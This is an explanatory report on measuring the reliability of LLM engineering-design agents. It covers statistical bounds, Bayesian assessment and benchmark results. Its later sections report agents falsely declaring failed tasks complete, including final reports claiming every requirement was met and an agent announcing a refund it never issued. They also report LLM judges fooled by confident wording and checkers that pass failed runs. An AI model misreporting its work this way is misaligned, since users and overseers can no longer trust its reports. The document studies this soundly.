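Nobody has published ρ for Engineering.ai. If it were as low as 0.05, the denominator would be 22.55, so the 432 cases would count as about 19 independent ones, and the bound on the failure rate would rise to about 14%. Testing more wings would hardly help, because the effective number of cases can never exceed 1/ρ, or 20, and even ten times as many cases would leave the bound at about 14%.

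The 14% is an approximation, best read as a sign of how fragile the 0.69% is. The formula correctly describes how much an average varies, but the chance of a perfectly clean record also depends on how failures are spread over projects. If failure rates vary smoothly from project to project (following a beta distribution), a correlation of 0.05 gives a bound of about 5%. If instead one project in 20 never fails and the other 19 fail in about half of their cases, the correlation is again 0.05, but the average failure rate is 49% and a clean record still turns up 5% of the time.

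The correlation would be lower if the LLM set up each wing from scratch, since its mistakes could then differ from wing to wing. Xu and colleagues put LLM use at 15,000 to 20,000 tokens (word fragments) per simulation case, which could suggest a fresh setup each time, but their pseudocode for the wings shows an ordinary loop.

Repeating the same task adds even less. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) measured a correlation of 0.78 between repeated runs of the same task by Anthropic's Sonnet model. At that correlation, five runs of one task count as 1.2 independent runs, and a hundred count as 1.3. Feng and colleagues' hundred repeats of one flow simulation may provide similarly little evidence about new problems.

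Small correlations also matter for conventional software. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) warns that ignoring even the slightest correlation between failures can, in the worst case, lead to dangerously optimistic claims.

### Retries

Engineering.ai allows three retries, so each case gets up to four tries. Suppose a system succeeds on 90% of its tries and the tries are independent. All four fail with probability 0.1⁴, or one in 10,000, so the system succeeds on 432 cases in a row with probability 0.9999^432, about 96%. At 80% per try, the probability is still about 50%. The 0.69% upper bound on the failure rate per case corresponds to 29% per try, so 432 straight successes cannot rule out a per-try failure rate that high.

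This matters little if the check is good, because a repaired failure then uses only some computer time. In practice, retries are rarely independent. A shape that crashes the meshing program once may crash it every time, and then the loop helps less than this calculation suggests.

When a mesh fails, Xu and colleagues' system applies a fix that also lowers the refinement settings by 20%, so the stresses calculated for the repaired wing may need rechecking.

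### Errors that the check misses

If a check misses a share m of failures at random, the bound rises by a factor of 1/(1 − m). Missing one failure in five raises it from 0.69% to 0.86%, a difference few users would care about.

Errors that the check cannot detect are a more serious problem. A test for completion, for example, will never detect a load that is missing a zero, however often it is run. If 5% of cases contain such undetectable errors, the true failure rate is at least 5%, whether 432 cases pass or 432,000. Zhao warns that errors in judging results can create false precision.

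Only a better check can lower the floor, and the bound then depends on how many cases get that check. If an engineer re-analysed 30 randomly chosen wings with a trustworthy method and found no errors, the bound on silent errors would be 9.5%. The other 402 completed runs would not lower it.

Retries let more wrong answers through a check's blind spots. Suppose that half of an agent's tries are right and that the check catches 80% of the wrong ones. On the first try, 50% of the cases are right and pass, 10% are wrong and pass, and 40% go back for another attempt. Allowing four tries raises the pass rate from 60% to 97%, but it also raises the rate of silent errors, meaning wrong answers that pass, from 10% to 16% of all cases.

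### A hundred tasks in a row

A firm that uses an agent every day needs long runs of success. If each task independently has a 99% chance of success, the chance that 100 in a row succeed is 37% (0.99^100). For a 95% chance of 100 clean tasks, the agent needs a success rate of 99.95% per task, and demonstrating that rate takes 5,841 clean trials. A run of 432 clean trials is still consistent with a failure rate as high as 0.69%, and at that rate the next 100 tasks would all succeed only half the time.

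In benchmarks that run the same task k times, pass^k is the rate at which all k runs succeed, and pass@k is the rate at which at least one does. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) uses pass^k.

An agent can solve most tasks at least once but few of them consistently. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) had agents attempt 507 business tasks 20 times each. Kimi-K3 solved 93.9% of the tasks at least once, but its estimated pass^20, the probability of succeeding on all 20 attempts at a task, was 17.6%. GPT-6 Astra ranked fifth on average success, with 58.3%, but second on pass^20, with 46.9%.

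Raising Astra's 58.3% average success rate to the 20th power also badly underestimates its pass^20, giving 0.002% instead of the measured 46.9%. An agent typically succeeds almost every time on some tasks and rarely on others, and the tasks it does reliably keep pass^20 high. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* found a similar split. Sonnet passed 24 of 87 tasks at least once in five runs, and 12 of those 24 every time.

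The power formula therefore suits a sequence of different tasks picked independently from the same mix, which is roughly how work arrives at a design office with varied projects. A firm that orders the same kind of bracket every week should measure the success rate on that bracket, which could be much higher or lower than the average.

### Starting from a belief

The confidence bound does not account for anything an engineer knew before the test. Bayesian statistics represents this knowledge as a prior, a probability distribution over possible failure rates, and updates it with the test results.

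The simplest prior is uniform, treating all failure rates from 0 to 100% as equally likely. After n clean trials, there is a 95% chance that the failure rate p is below 1 − 0.05^(1/(n+1)). For 432 trials, this bound is again 0.69%. The chance that the next trial succeeds is (n + 1)/(n + 2), which is 99.8% after 432 clean trials and 67% after one.

The uniform prior gives an untested agent only a 1% chance of being at least 99% reliable, so it is less neutral than it may look. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* points out that different priors meant to express ignorance can lead to conflicting conclusions. With the Jeffreys prior, another common choice, the bound for 432 clean trials is about 0.44%.

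The prior matters most for claims of perfection. Suppose an engineer reads the code that draws and meshes the wings, and gives it a 50% chance of never failing on wings of this kind. If the other 50% is spread evenly over all failure rates, 432 cases without a failure raise that chance to 99.8%. If the only alternative is a failure rate of one in a thousand, the same cases raise it to only 61%, because code that fails so rarely would pass all 432 about 65% of the time.

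### Where testing runs out

Two papers from 1993 argue that testing alone cannot establish the very low failure rates required of life-critical software. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) consider a system whose probability of failure in a ten-hour mission must be no more than 10⁻⁹. Its mean time to failure would have to be about 10¹⁰ hours. Testers running one copy would expect to wait 1.14 million years for the first failure, or 114 years if they ran ten thousand copies at once.

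Developers could try to shorten the wait by fixing each fault as it appears and extrapolating the improvement. In one experimental program that Butler and Finelli examined, the failure probability per input fell from 98% after the first fix to 0.08% after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would reach the required level after 23 fixes, but finding the 23rd bug would take about 340,000 years.

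Another idea is to have separate teams write three versions of a program and use the majority output. If each version fails once in a million runs, and the failures are independent, two versions fail together about three times in a trillion runs. Butler and Finelli object that no feasible test can confirm independence, because testers would have to measure joint failures that almost never happen. In an experiment where failures were common enough to measure, Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs and found far more joint failures than independence predicts.

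The objection also applies to LLM agents that check one another's work. Engineering.ai uses one LLM in all five roles, so a misconception in one role may well recur in the others.

*Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) reaches the same conclusion with a Bayesian argument. An observer with no prior knowledge who has seen a system run for some time without failure should give it even odds of running that long again without failure. This observer would therefore need to see 10⁹ failure-free hours to support a median time to failure of 10⁹ hours. An observer who can test for only 1,000 hours essentially has to start out believing in a median of a million hours in order to believe it after the test.

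Such a belief needs its own evidence, and Littlewood and Strigini find the usual sources too weak. A developer's track record adds little, because by the (n + 1)/(n + 2) rule a team with five successes in five projects has only an 86% chance of a sixth. Formal proofs can contain errors, and they apply to a description of the system, which may not match the system itself. Debugging brings diminishing returns, because the faults that cause frequent failures show up first. In test data from a command and control system, total testing time grew nearly twelvefold while mean time to failure grew less than fourfold.

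Few design agents need a failure rate of 10⁻⁹, because engineers normally test a part before anyone's life depends on it. Butler and Finelli also allow an exception for systems that rarely get requests and are quick to test. If a system gets one input a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, about 16 days of testing could show that it meets their target.

Design agents get few requests, but testing them is slow. A firm that gives its agent 1,000 tasks a year and accepts one wrong result per decade needs a failure rate of one in 10,000. Demonstrating that rate takes 29,956 tasks without a failure. If each takes 87.5 seconds, as Upadhyay and Reinhart's bracket did, one computer can finish them in a month. At an hour per result, an engineer would need about 17 working years to check them.

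Two decades after their first paper, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) observed in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* that cheap computers had made very long simulated tests feasible, and that more of the doubt now concerned whether the test software and the method of judging results could be trusted. They also argued that the limit on what can be validated depends on the system, the available evidence and how much testing someone will pay for, rejecting the common reading that they had set a fixed limit, such as a failure probability of 10⁻⁴.

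### Combining tests with other evidence

The most developed reply to these papers is conservative Bayesian inference. An assessor states only the beliefs that the evidence supports, and the method then finds the worst conclusion that any prior consistent with those beliefs would give. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) works through the simple case of an expert who makes one claim about a system but is not certain of it.

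Suppose an engineer has reviewed the wing template and is 90% sure that it fails in at most one case in 1,000. The remaining 10% allows for any failure rate, including a template that always fails, so the worst-case chance of failure in the next case is about 10%. *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced* (Littlewood, Salako and colleagues, 2020) gives a formula for updating this figure after a test with no failures. After 432 independent cases without a failure, it falls to 0.11%, because the test has ruled out the disasters that the review might have missed. Further successes would bring the figure closer to 0.1% but not below it, because the engineer didn't claim a failure rate lower than that.

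This is much more encouraging than the 1993 arguments, but it depends on the engineer's 90% being justified. It can also require far more testing than an ordinary Bayesian analysis. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) calculates how many failure-free trials would support a 99% chance that the next 46 requests all succeed. With a uniform prior, the requirement is 4,602. If the assessor keeps only two facts from that prior, the chance that the failure rate is below one in a million and the chance that it is below one in 10,000, the requirement rises to 46,861. The difference of about 42,000 trials comes from the other details of the uniform prior, which an assessor may have no evidence for.

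In this framework, an assessor can express evidence from design and proof as a probability of perfection, meaning the probability that the software has no relevant faults. Littlewood and Strigini suggested in 2011 that good development practice is better evidence for perfection than for any particular failure rate. According to Salako and Muhammad, if an assessor can justify some probability of perfection, the worst-case chance of future success approaches 100% as the run of successes grows. A single failure removes that benefit because it shows that the software has a relevant fault.

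For design agents, this is an argument for moving work from the LLM into ordinary code. An engineer might prove that a unit converter is correct, or nearly prove that a template with five dimensions is. It is hard to see what would count as proof that an LLM will read a client's brief correctly.

Littlewood and Strigini report that some colleagues they respect reject assigning probabilities to design faults, because they consider it infeasible and a temptation to self-delusion. Littlewood and Strigini answer that the uncertainty exists whether or not anyone quantifies it, and that even a dispute over which development practices are best is about how often the resulting systems will fail. This seems right, although a number based on a guessed prior can easily look more reliable than it is.

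### When the model or the harness changes

A success rate describes one combination of model and harness. If either changes, the count of successes restarts at zero unless someone can argue that the old evidence still applies. Zhao notes that a change in hardware or environment can also invalidate a reliability claim.

Even restarting the count after a failure can be too generous. When a test reveals a fault, developers fix it and begin a new test. Salako and Muhammad, drawing on earlier work by Littlewood and Wright, explain that it is more cautious to keep the old record, including the failure, and assume that the fix changed nothing. Under the uniform prior, one failure then raises the total number of trials required from 4,602 to 9,229. A fix can also introduce a new fault, and Littlewood and Strigini point out that there is no limit to how much worse a bad fix can make a system.

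How strongly an old version's record supports a new version depends on how confident the assessor is that the new version is no worse. Littlewood and colleagues calculate this for an old version with a known failure rate. If that rate is 0.1% and the assessor is 90% sure that the new version is at least as good, the worst-case chance that the new version fails on its next task is 1 − 0.9 × 0.999, or about 10%. The new version needs trials of its own without failures to lower this figure.

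Even if a new version is certain to be better, an assessor who reuses the old version's prior can end up too optimistic after a clean test, because the update can make a remaining fault harder to detect. Suppose there was a 90% chance that the old version was flawless and a 10% chance that it failed in 5% of cases, and that the update is certain to reduce that 5% to 1%. A test of 100 cases would almost always produce at least one failure at a 5% failure rate, but at a 1% rate it would produce none 37% of the time. After a clean test, the expected failure rate of the new version is 0.039%, about twelve times what the assessor would calculate from the old prior.

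The case for counting earlier successes after a system changes is strongest for the parts that stayed the same. If a developer replaces the LLM in Engineering.ai, the 432 completions remain evidence about the code that draws and meshes the wings, unless the new LLM rewrites that code. Either way, evidence about how the old LLM chose the loads doesn't automatically apply to the new one.

Developers can also run the old and new versions on the same tasks. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* compares settings in this way with McNemar's test, which is based on the tasks that only one setting solves consistently. If the old version consistently solved 100 independently chosen tasks and the new one does too, developers can be 95% confident that the update has broken at most 3% of such tasks. A test of this size can catch a bad update, but it is far too small to show that a claim of 99.9%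 reliability still holds for the new version.

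## Controlled tests that check the result as well as the run

A benchmark fixes its tasks and its rule for success before the agent starts, so a developer has less room to prepare for one particular job. The meaning of the score still depends on that rule. If the rule counts only completed runs, the score is the same kind of number as Xu and colleagues' 432, and the same agent can score much lower when the rule also checks the numbers and files the agent delivers.

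### One agent, two success rates

Two 2025 figures for Foam-Agent show how large the difference can be. The agent turns a written request into a flow simulation in OpenFOAM, the solver that Engineering.ai also uses. *Foam-Agent 2.0* (Yue, Somasekharan and colleagues, 2025) reported a success rate of 88.2% on 110 cases, while *CFDLLMBench* (Somasekharan, Yue and colleagues, 2025) reported 33.6% for the same agent. The two papers share several authors, so the lower figure did not come from a rival group.

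Both success rates come from Foam-Agent running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024. In a later text on the agent, Yue, Somasekharan and colleagues (2025) confirm that the 110 cases are those of CFDLLMBench. The benchmark paper also cites version 2.0 of the agent. The two rates come from different runs, however, since 97 cases completed in one and 92 in the other, and the code may have changed in between. The difference in completed cases explains 5 of the 60 cases between the two success rates, and the other 55 come from the different criteria for success.

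For Yue and colleagues, a case succeeded if the simulation ran. Somasekharan and colleagues also compared the computed flow with a reference solution, using the normalised mean squared error:

NMSE = Σ(y − ŷ)² / Σy²,

where y is the reference value at each point and ŷ is the agent's value. A case passed if the NMSE was at most 10%. This is more generous than it sounds, because the errors are squared. If the air should move at 10 metres per second everywhere and the agent's simulation has it moving at 13, the NMSE is 9% and the case passes. So even the lower figure is lenient by engineering standards.

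The exact threshold matters little. At 1%, which corresponds to a typical error of a tenth of the size of the values, 29 cases pass instead of 37. At 15%, 38 pass. Most of the failures were not close, since the published averages imply that about 35 of the 92 completed runs had an NMSE above 30%, a typical error of more than half the size of the values.

Foam-Agent's recovery loop contributed to the gap. When a run crashes, an LLM "reviewer" reads the error and edits the input files, for up to ten rounds in Yue and colleagues' tests. Somasekharan and colleagues ran the agent with and without the reviewer. Adding it raised the number of completed cases from 41 to 92, but the number of correct ones rose only from 22 to 37, so the share of completed runs that were correct fell from 54% to 40%. The loop stops as soon as a run completes, so it doesn't correct runs that complete with wrong results.

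Both success rates are out of date, since current models are far stronger than Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The agent also had an advantage, because its library of worked examples comes from OpenFOAM's tutorials and the 110 cases are variations on 11 of those tutorials. The useful finding is the size of the gap between how often the simulations ran and how often their results were right. Yue and colleagues have since relabelled the 88.2% as "execution success" and describe checking the results as future work.

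### Results that someone else can recompute

City planners use wind simulations to compare designs, for example to see which layout exposes pedestrians to strong winds. *Does a completed simulation run mean a usable urban wind result* presents UrbanWind-AgentBench, a benchmark that tests whether an outsider could recompute such a comparison from what the agent delivers. The developers have tested agents on 30 of its 200 tasks, the ones for which they had built independent reference results.

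Each task has a public contract listing what the agent may vary, what it must hold fixed, the numerical limits and the files to deliver. One task asks how the roughness of the ground affects the wind in a city. The agent runs three simulations with roughness lengths of 0.002, 0.02 and 0.2 metres, and must keep the wind speed, wind direction, mesh and turbulence model the same in all three. If it changes the wind speed in one, all three will still run, but nobody can tell which change caused the difference in the results. Xu and colleagues' comparison of airfoils would have broken a contract like this, because speed and angle varied along with the shape.

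The agent can earn up to 60 structural points for delivering every file in readable form, recording the commands and software versions it used, supplying the solver's raw output, linking each reported number to a raw file, and explaining its conclusion. Up to 40 more points are numerical. After the agent stops, a separate program recomputes the results from the raw output and compares them with a reference that the agent has never seen. In one task, the agent gets 12 points for valid raw data, 8 if its reported tables match that data, 5 if the program can recompute the main result, and 15 for agreeing with the reference.

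The developers first tested a base agent, an LLM that issues commands and reads the responses. It scored at least 60 on 28 of the 30 tasks but earned credit for its numbers on only 6. On 22 tasks it scored exactly 60, producing tidy files but earning no credit for the numbers in them.

The 22 simulations did not necessarily have the wrong physics, because an agent can lose all its numerical points by leaving one file off a list. But a colleague checking the work then has the same problem as the scoring program, and has to trust the reported number or redo the analysis.

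The developers then put the same model in WindPilot, a harness that checks the work before accepting it. Ordinary code compares the solver's actual settings with the contract, recomputes results from the raw data and detects files left over from earlier runs. If these checks pass, an LLM reviews the evidence, at most twice per task. Any problems go back to the agent for repair. With WindPilot, the agent earned numerical credit on 17 tasks instead of 6, and its mean score rose from 62.5 to 72.5. It also took an average of 105 steps instead of 130.

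| Type of task | Tasks | Mean score, base agent | Mean score, WindPilot | Numerical credit, base agent | Numerical credit, WindPilot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incoming wind and boundaries | 13 | 56.5 | 75.0 | 0 | 8 |
| Flow around buildings | 16 | 67.4 | 68.6 | 6 | 8 |
| Meshing | 1 | 60 | 100 | 0 | 1 |

About 80% of the gain came from tasks about the incoming wind, and most of the rest came from the one meshing task. The checks barely changed the average on the flow simulations around buildings, which are closer to what a planner needs.

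Stating the rules more prominently did not help. In an intermediate version, the developers gave the agent an isolated workspace and prompts based on the contract, but no new checks. On the 28 tasks they could compare, its mean score was 62.3, against 62.6 for the base agent. The mean rose to 70.5 when they added the coded checks, the review and a guard on running time. They added all three at once, so their separate effects are unknown.

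The 17 calls for caution because any positive numerical score counts, and only 3 of the 30 tasks earned full marks. The agent attempted each task once under each condition, and the 95% interval for the gain in mean score runs from 3.6 to 16.7 points. The model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, is small and cheap, and a stronger one might make fewer errors for the harness to repair. The same team built both the benchmark and the harness, and compared successive versions of WindPilot on these 30 tasks, so the gain on new tasks could be smaller.

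### One failed task, step by step

In Task 094, the agent has to determine how heat from the ground changes the vertical exchange of air in a city. It must simulate one case without heating and two with it, and deliver the raw velocities each result is based on.

The base agent ran all three simulations and submitted its work at step 137, but it had left the first case's raw velocities off the list that links results to files. The scoring program therefore could not recompute the main result, and the task scored 60.

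With WindPilot, the same task went as follows:

1. At step 91, the harness ran an automatic check, which it does late in a task to leave time for repairs.
2. At step 92, the agent declared the task complete, and its files passed every coded check.
3. The LLM reviewer found that the heat flux at the ground did not match the contract. The reported errors in mass conservation also differed from those in the solver's log, and the records of the runs were incomplete.
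4. The agent corrected the heat settings, reran all three simulations and declared completion again at step 115.
5. A second review found that the records did not identify the new runs, and that the listed post-processing could not reproduce the reported results.
6. The agent fixed the records, added the missing script and submitted the work at step 130.

The wrong heat flux was a silent error that passed coded checks the developers had written for this kind of work. If the agent had stopped at step 92, it would have delivered a well-documented simulation of the wrong situation. The reviewer, the same small model in a separate role, caught the error by comparing the contract with evidence from the runs.

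The final score of 85 included 60 structural points and 25 for raw data and recomputation, so it appears that none were earned for agreeing with the reference. After two reviews and a complete rerun, an outsider could trace the answer back to its raw data, but the answer still did not match the reference.

The reviewer also did not approve the final version, because the agent had already used its two reviews. In 57 reviews across the 30 tasks, the reviewer asked for repairs 34 times, found too little evidence 14 times and approved 9 times, so at least 21 tasks ended without an approval.

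### Checking files from 26 engineering programs

Flow simulation is only one part of a design agent's work. In *EngiWorld*, Gao, Qu and colleagues (2026) built 1,301 tasks in 26 programs, covering mechanical parts, simulation, machining, circuit boards, buildings and 3D graphics. To limit the cost, they ran each of seven models once on each of 306 tasks from the set.

Engineers wrote the acceptance criteria for each task, and an AI turned them into a checking program, or verifier. When the agent stops, the verifier reopens the delivered files and measures what is in them. For a machined part, it might check that a cross-section matches the required profile to within a few hundredths of a millimetre and that a drilled hole is clear of material. For a simulation, it checks the assigned material, loads and supports as well as the computed response, so it can catch errors like the bracket's missing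 zero. A task normally succeeds only if every criterion is met. In optimisation tasks, a design that breaks any constraint scores zero, and the others score between 0 and 1 for quality.

| Type of task | Tasks | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| One named program | 175 | 50.3 | 44.6 |
| Building a model from drawings | 36 | 66.7 | 50.0 |
| Optimising a design | 33 | 32.8 | 36.4 |
| Choosing the right program | 28 | 25.0 | 17.9 |
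| Passing work between programs | 24 | 8.3 | 4.2 |
| Free choice of method | 10 | 50.0 | 40.0 |
| All tasks (score out of 100) | 306 | 44.7 | 38.6 |

These were the two best models. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, the model in the wind tests, scored 25.9. No model earned any points on 129 of the 306 tasks. All seven models date from July to September 2026, so newer models may well do better.

The optimisation results are relevant to Engineering.ai because it was also supposed to find the best design within limits. Across the seven models, 169 of 231 optimisation runs scored zero, mostly because the design broke a constraint. Comparing the quality of only the remaining designs would hide the most common failure.

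Agents almost always failed when the work passed through several programs, succeeding in 6 of 168 runs. In one failed run, a drawing lost its scale when the agent imported it into the next program. In another, the agent entered a load as a pressure when the task called for a force. Four of the tasks also had a version in which the agent could choose its own software and method, and only the final design was checked. Agents succeeded in 13 of 28 runs of that version and in none of 28 runs of the original. So the models could often produce the design, but not with the prescribed software and method. Engineering.ai fixes the sequence of programs in advance, which makes its job easier than the one in these tests.

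#### Wrong declarations of completion

When the stronger models failed, they usually declared the task complete anyway. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 87% of its failed runs and Claude Opus 5 in 74%. The share for Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash was only 40%, but mainly because it ran out of turns more often. In one false success, the agent cut a fluid channel into the wrong face of a part. In another, the agent gave a mounting hole a role that did not match the circuit board. Both final reports stated that the work met every requirement.

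A user needs a slightly different figure, the chance that a declaration of completion is wrong, which can be estimated from Gao and colleagues' results. If every run that earned points ended in a declaration, 51 to 58% of GPT-5.6 Sol's declarations and 41 to 48% of Claude Opus 5's were false. The ranges are wide because the number of optimisation runs with partial scores is not public for each model. In this test, a task that GPT-5.6 Sol declared complete was barely more likely to be complete than its average task.

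Letting an agent look at its own work did not reliably help. Gao and colleagues gave agents that work through text commands a tool for viewing images, including pictures of the parts they had made. On tasks without a reference drawing, GPT-5.6 Sol's score fell from 48.1 to 41.5. An agent can see from a picture that a hole is missing, but it cannot confirm that a hole is 8.0 mm deep. Cui and colleagues' last automatic check, in which a vision model looks at the finished designs, has the same limitation.

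### What agents report about their own work

False success is also common outside engineering. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, studied 9,876 simulated customer-service conversations with agents from eight model families. After each conversation, a program compared the company's database with the state it should have been in. In airline and retail tasks, 45 to 48% of failures were false successes, such as an agent announcing a refund it had never issued. The rate ranged from 13% of failures for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking, a reasoning model that often reasoned that an action should have worked instead of checking whether it had.

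In a third set of tasks, about telecom support, the simulated customer could check the state of the system independently, and only 3% of failures were false successes. This fits the idea that independent checks discourage false claims, but telecom was the only domain with such checks, and it differed from the others in other ways too. Among coding agents using older models such as GPT-4o, false successes made up 75.8% of the failures in which the agent had reported a status, counting only agent designs that sometimes report failure.

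Advani also tested whether another LLM could spot false successes by reading the conversation transcript. Judges were scored by AUROC, the probability that a judge rates a randomly chosen false success as more suspicious than a randomly chosen real one. Random guessing scores 0.5. None of the five judge models scored above 0.65 with any prompt, even one that included the full task specification. The judges tended to treat confident wording as evidence of success. A simple statistical classifier trained on labelled examples scored 0.83. When each method could flag a tenth of the conversations for human review, the classifier caught 72% of the false successes and the best LLM judge caught 13%. But half of the classifier's flags were false alarms, and it would need new examples for each kind of work.

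These results come from tasks such as refunds and flight changes, so the percentages do not carry over to designing brackets. The judges' weakness is still a good reason to be suspicious of a design agent whose only check is a second LLM reading the first one's account. WindPilot's reviewer, by contrast, could compare the contract, the run records and summaries of the solver's logs, and WindPilot's coded checks had already tested the files.

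### Errors in the checkers

Automatic checkers can be wrong. In *Phantom Success, Silent Failure*, Song, Zhang and colleagues (2026) looked for errors in the checkers of three benchmarks for simulated robot arms. They found 61 defects in 49 of the 142 tasks. Forty of the defects let a failed run pass, and 21 marked a valid run as failed.

In one task, the robot must place an object on a stand. The checker tests whether the object is within 3 cm of the stand horizontally and whether the robot has received the command to open its gripper, but it does not test the object's height. Song and colleagues had the robot hold a computer mouse 21 cm above the stand and sent the open command. The checker recorded a success while the mouse was still in the gripper. Another checker made the opposite error. It rejected a stapler that the robot had put down correctly on its mat, because the stapler was turned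 by 5 degrees, although the instruction did not mention the angle.

To find such cases, Song and colleagues had an LLM read each instruction and its checker's code, then propose situations in which the two would disagree. The LLM proposed 568 and staged them in the simulator, and the checker gave the predicted verdict in 183. A second model, which saw pictures of the scene but not the code, rejected about two-thirds of these. Two people confirmed all 61 defects that remained after duplicates were removed, and found no real defects in a sample of 50 rejected cases. The method can find only errors that appear in situations the LLM proposes, so there may be more.

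Many of the errors had gone unnoticed because the benchmarks' developers had tested the checkers mainly on expert demonstrations. An expert who places the mouse on the stand never produces the situation in which the checker fails, but agents often produce situations like that.

Song and colleagues also repaired the checkers and used them to rescore robot-control models. Success rates fell by about 3 to 4 percentage points on one benchmark and rose by up to 9.1 points on another. The order of the models did not change on any of the three benchmarks, so a benchmark with faulty checkers may still show which model is better. Results on single tasks changed much more. On a task to ring a bell, one model lost all its successes because its gripper had always stopped above the bell without touching it. The original score was therefore useless for judging whether the model could ring the bell, and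 more runs graded by the same checker would not have revealed the problem.

Gao and colleagues audited their engineering verifiers, which accepted all 96 sampled expert reference solutions, after some repairs, and all 85 valid alternatives, such as an analysis done in Abaqus instead of ANSYS. The verifiers also rejected all 42 faulty submissions, but these were either empty or reported results without the files behind them. An empty folder is much easier to reject than a complete model with one wrong load, and the published audit has no figures for the harder kind. The procedure that Song and colleagues used on robots should work here too, since an LLM can read a task and its verifier and then try to build a wrong part that passes.

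Engineers can also disagree with a checker that works as intended, as Rodrigues and colleagues' reviewer did over the depth of a bracket. That disagreement was about what the client meant, so fixing the code can't settle it.

### What benchmarks leave out

Benchmark tasks are clearer than most real briefs. The prompts in CFDLLMBench name the solver and give the time step, and the wind contracts define the formula and units of the main result. Gao and colleagues had experts review every task for ambiguity. This clarity makes grading fair, but it removes the work of finding out what the client wants, where an agent's mistakes can spoil everything that follows. Real work can be easier in other ways, because a client can answer questions and a person following the work may notice a silent error before the agent builds on it.

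Every task in EngiWorld also has a known solution, so the benchmark does not penalize an agent that would deliver a design even for an impossible request. Real clients sometimes ask for a part that cannot be both as light and as strong as they want, and a good engineer tells them so. Upadhyay and Reinhart's system, which reworked three deliberately invalid prompts into valid ones, would be risky with such a client.

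The reference results are mostly simulations too. Both the wind benchmark and CFDLLMBench compare the agent's OpenFOAM results with other OpenFOAM results, so a perfect score means the agent reproduced an expert's simulation. If the expert's model leaves out something important, the agent's can leave it out too and still pass. A benchmark without physical tests cannot detect this omission. Nehme and colleagues' robots passed in simulation but failed on the real course for this kind of reason.

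An overall score also depends on the mix of tasks. Gao and colleagues drew all but ten of their tasks in groups of four or five, one group for each combination of program, type of task and way of operating the software. Each combination therefore counts about equally, which is not true of the work at any engineering firm. A firm that designs only sheet-metal parts in SolidWorks would do better to look at the results for SolidWorks, but even if an agent passed all five tasks in a combination, its failure rate on such tasks could be as high as 45% at 95% confidence. The firm would learn more by testing the agent on a few dozen of its own finished projects, for which it already knows the loads, the final design and whether the part held up.

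## Tests on varied, unfamiliar and repeated cases

Every reliability claim has an operating range, the set of design problems the developer says it applies to. Test cases cover that range well if they include every kind of problem in it. For the success rate to be realistic, the mix of test problems must also roughly match the mix users will bring.

### How the mix of problems changes a success rate

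Zhang, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *HALO*, tested agents on 52 tasks in nanophotonics, the design of tiny structures that steer light. They compared three ways of using an LLM. In the fixed workflow, the LLM fills in a structured form and ordinary code runs the simulation. A freer agent plans its own steps but still has to simulate through the form, and the freest writes its own simulation code. With Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, the success rates were:

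| Source of the task | Tasks | Fixed workflow | Freer agent, same form | Agent writing its own code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The lab's earlier projects | 20 | 95% | 95% | 90% |
| Published papers | 21 | 67% | 57% | 86% |
| Open-ended goals | 11 | 45% | 55% | 64% |

Suppose 80% of a lab's work resembles its earlier projects, 15% resembles the tasks from papers and 5% is open-ended. The lab could expect about 88% success from either the fixed workflow or the code-writing agent. If instead 5% resembles earlier projects and 80% is open-ended, expected success drops to 51% for the fixed workflow and 68% for the code-writing agent. Whether the agent's extra freedom is worthwhile therefore depends on these proportions, which software engineers call an operational profile. It also depends on the model. Gemini 2.5 Flash averaged 50% across the three types of work with the fixed workflow but only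 32% when it wrote its own code.

These rates may be generous, because the LLM that designs a device also writes the script that decides whether the device passes.

A large number of cases doesn't guarantee good coverage. Xu and colleagues' 432 wings form a dense grid in five dimensions, but everything else about the job stays the same.

### Covering a wing-design claim with twelve cases

Suppose a developer wants to claim that an agent reliably designs small drone wings. Wings differ in internal layout (topology), material and loads. Clients also word their briefs differently, some briefs contain mistakes, and software versions change. Three layouts, three materials, three sets of loads and two options for each of the other factors give 3 × 3 × 3 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 216 combinations. The 432 wings all come from one brief, so they cover only one of these combinations.

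Testing all 216 could be expensive. Pairwise testing, a standard method for conventional software, requires only that every pair of options appears together in at least one case. The idea is that many bugs need only one or two particular conditions to show up, such as a carbon-fibre skin and an old solver version that can't model layered materials. Twelve cases are enough here:

| Case | Inside the wing | Skin | Load | Brief | Software | Input |
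|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ribs and spars | Aluminium | Steady lift | Short | Old | Sound |
| 2 | Ribs and spars | Carbon fibre | Hard landing | Full | Old | Sound |
| 3 | Ribs and spars | Nylon | Vibration | Full | New | Sound |
| 4 | Foam | Aluminium | Hard landing | Full | New | Sound |
| 5 | Foam | Carbon fibre | Vibration | Short | New | Sound |
| 6 | Foam | Nylon | Steady lift | Full | Old | Sound |
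| 7 | Lattice | Aluminium | Vibration | Full | Old | Sound |
| 8 | Lattice | Carbon fibre | Steady lift | Full | New | Sound |
| 9 | Lattice | Nylon | Hard landing | Short | New | Sound |
| 10 | Ribs and spars | Carbon fibre | Vibration | Short | New | Faulty: stiffness in the wrong unit |
| 11 | Foam | Nylon | Hard landing | Full | Old | Faulty: gap in the supplied outline |
| 12 | Lattice | Aluminium | Steady lift | Full | New | Faulty: mass limit below the mass of the skin |

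The first nine cases include every pair of options from the other five dimensions. The faulty inputs need separate cases because the agent should respond to them by stopping or asking a question, which leaves little evidence of how it would have handled the rest of the job.

Pairwise testing can miss failures that need three conditions at once. For example, no case has a carbon-fibre skin over a lattice in a hard landing. The method also covers only the dimensions the developer thought of.

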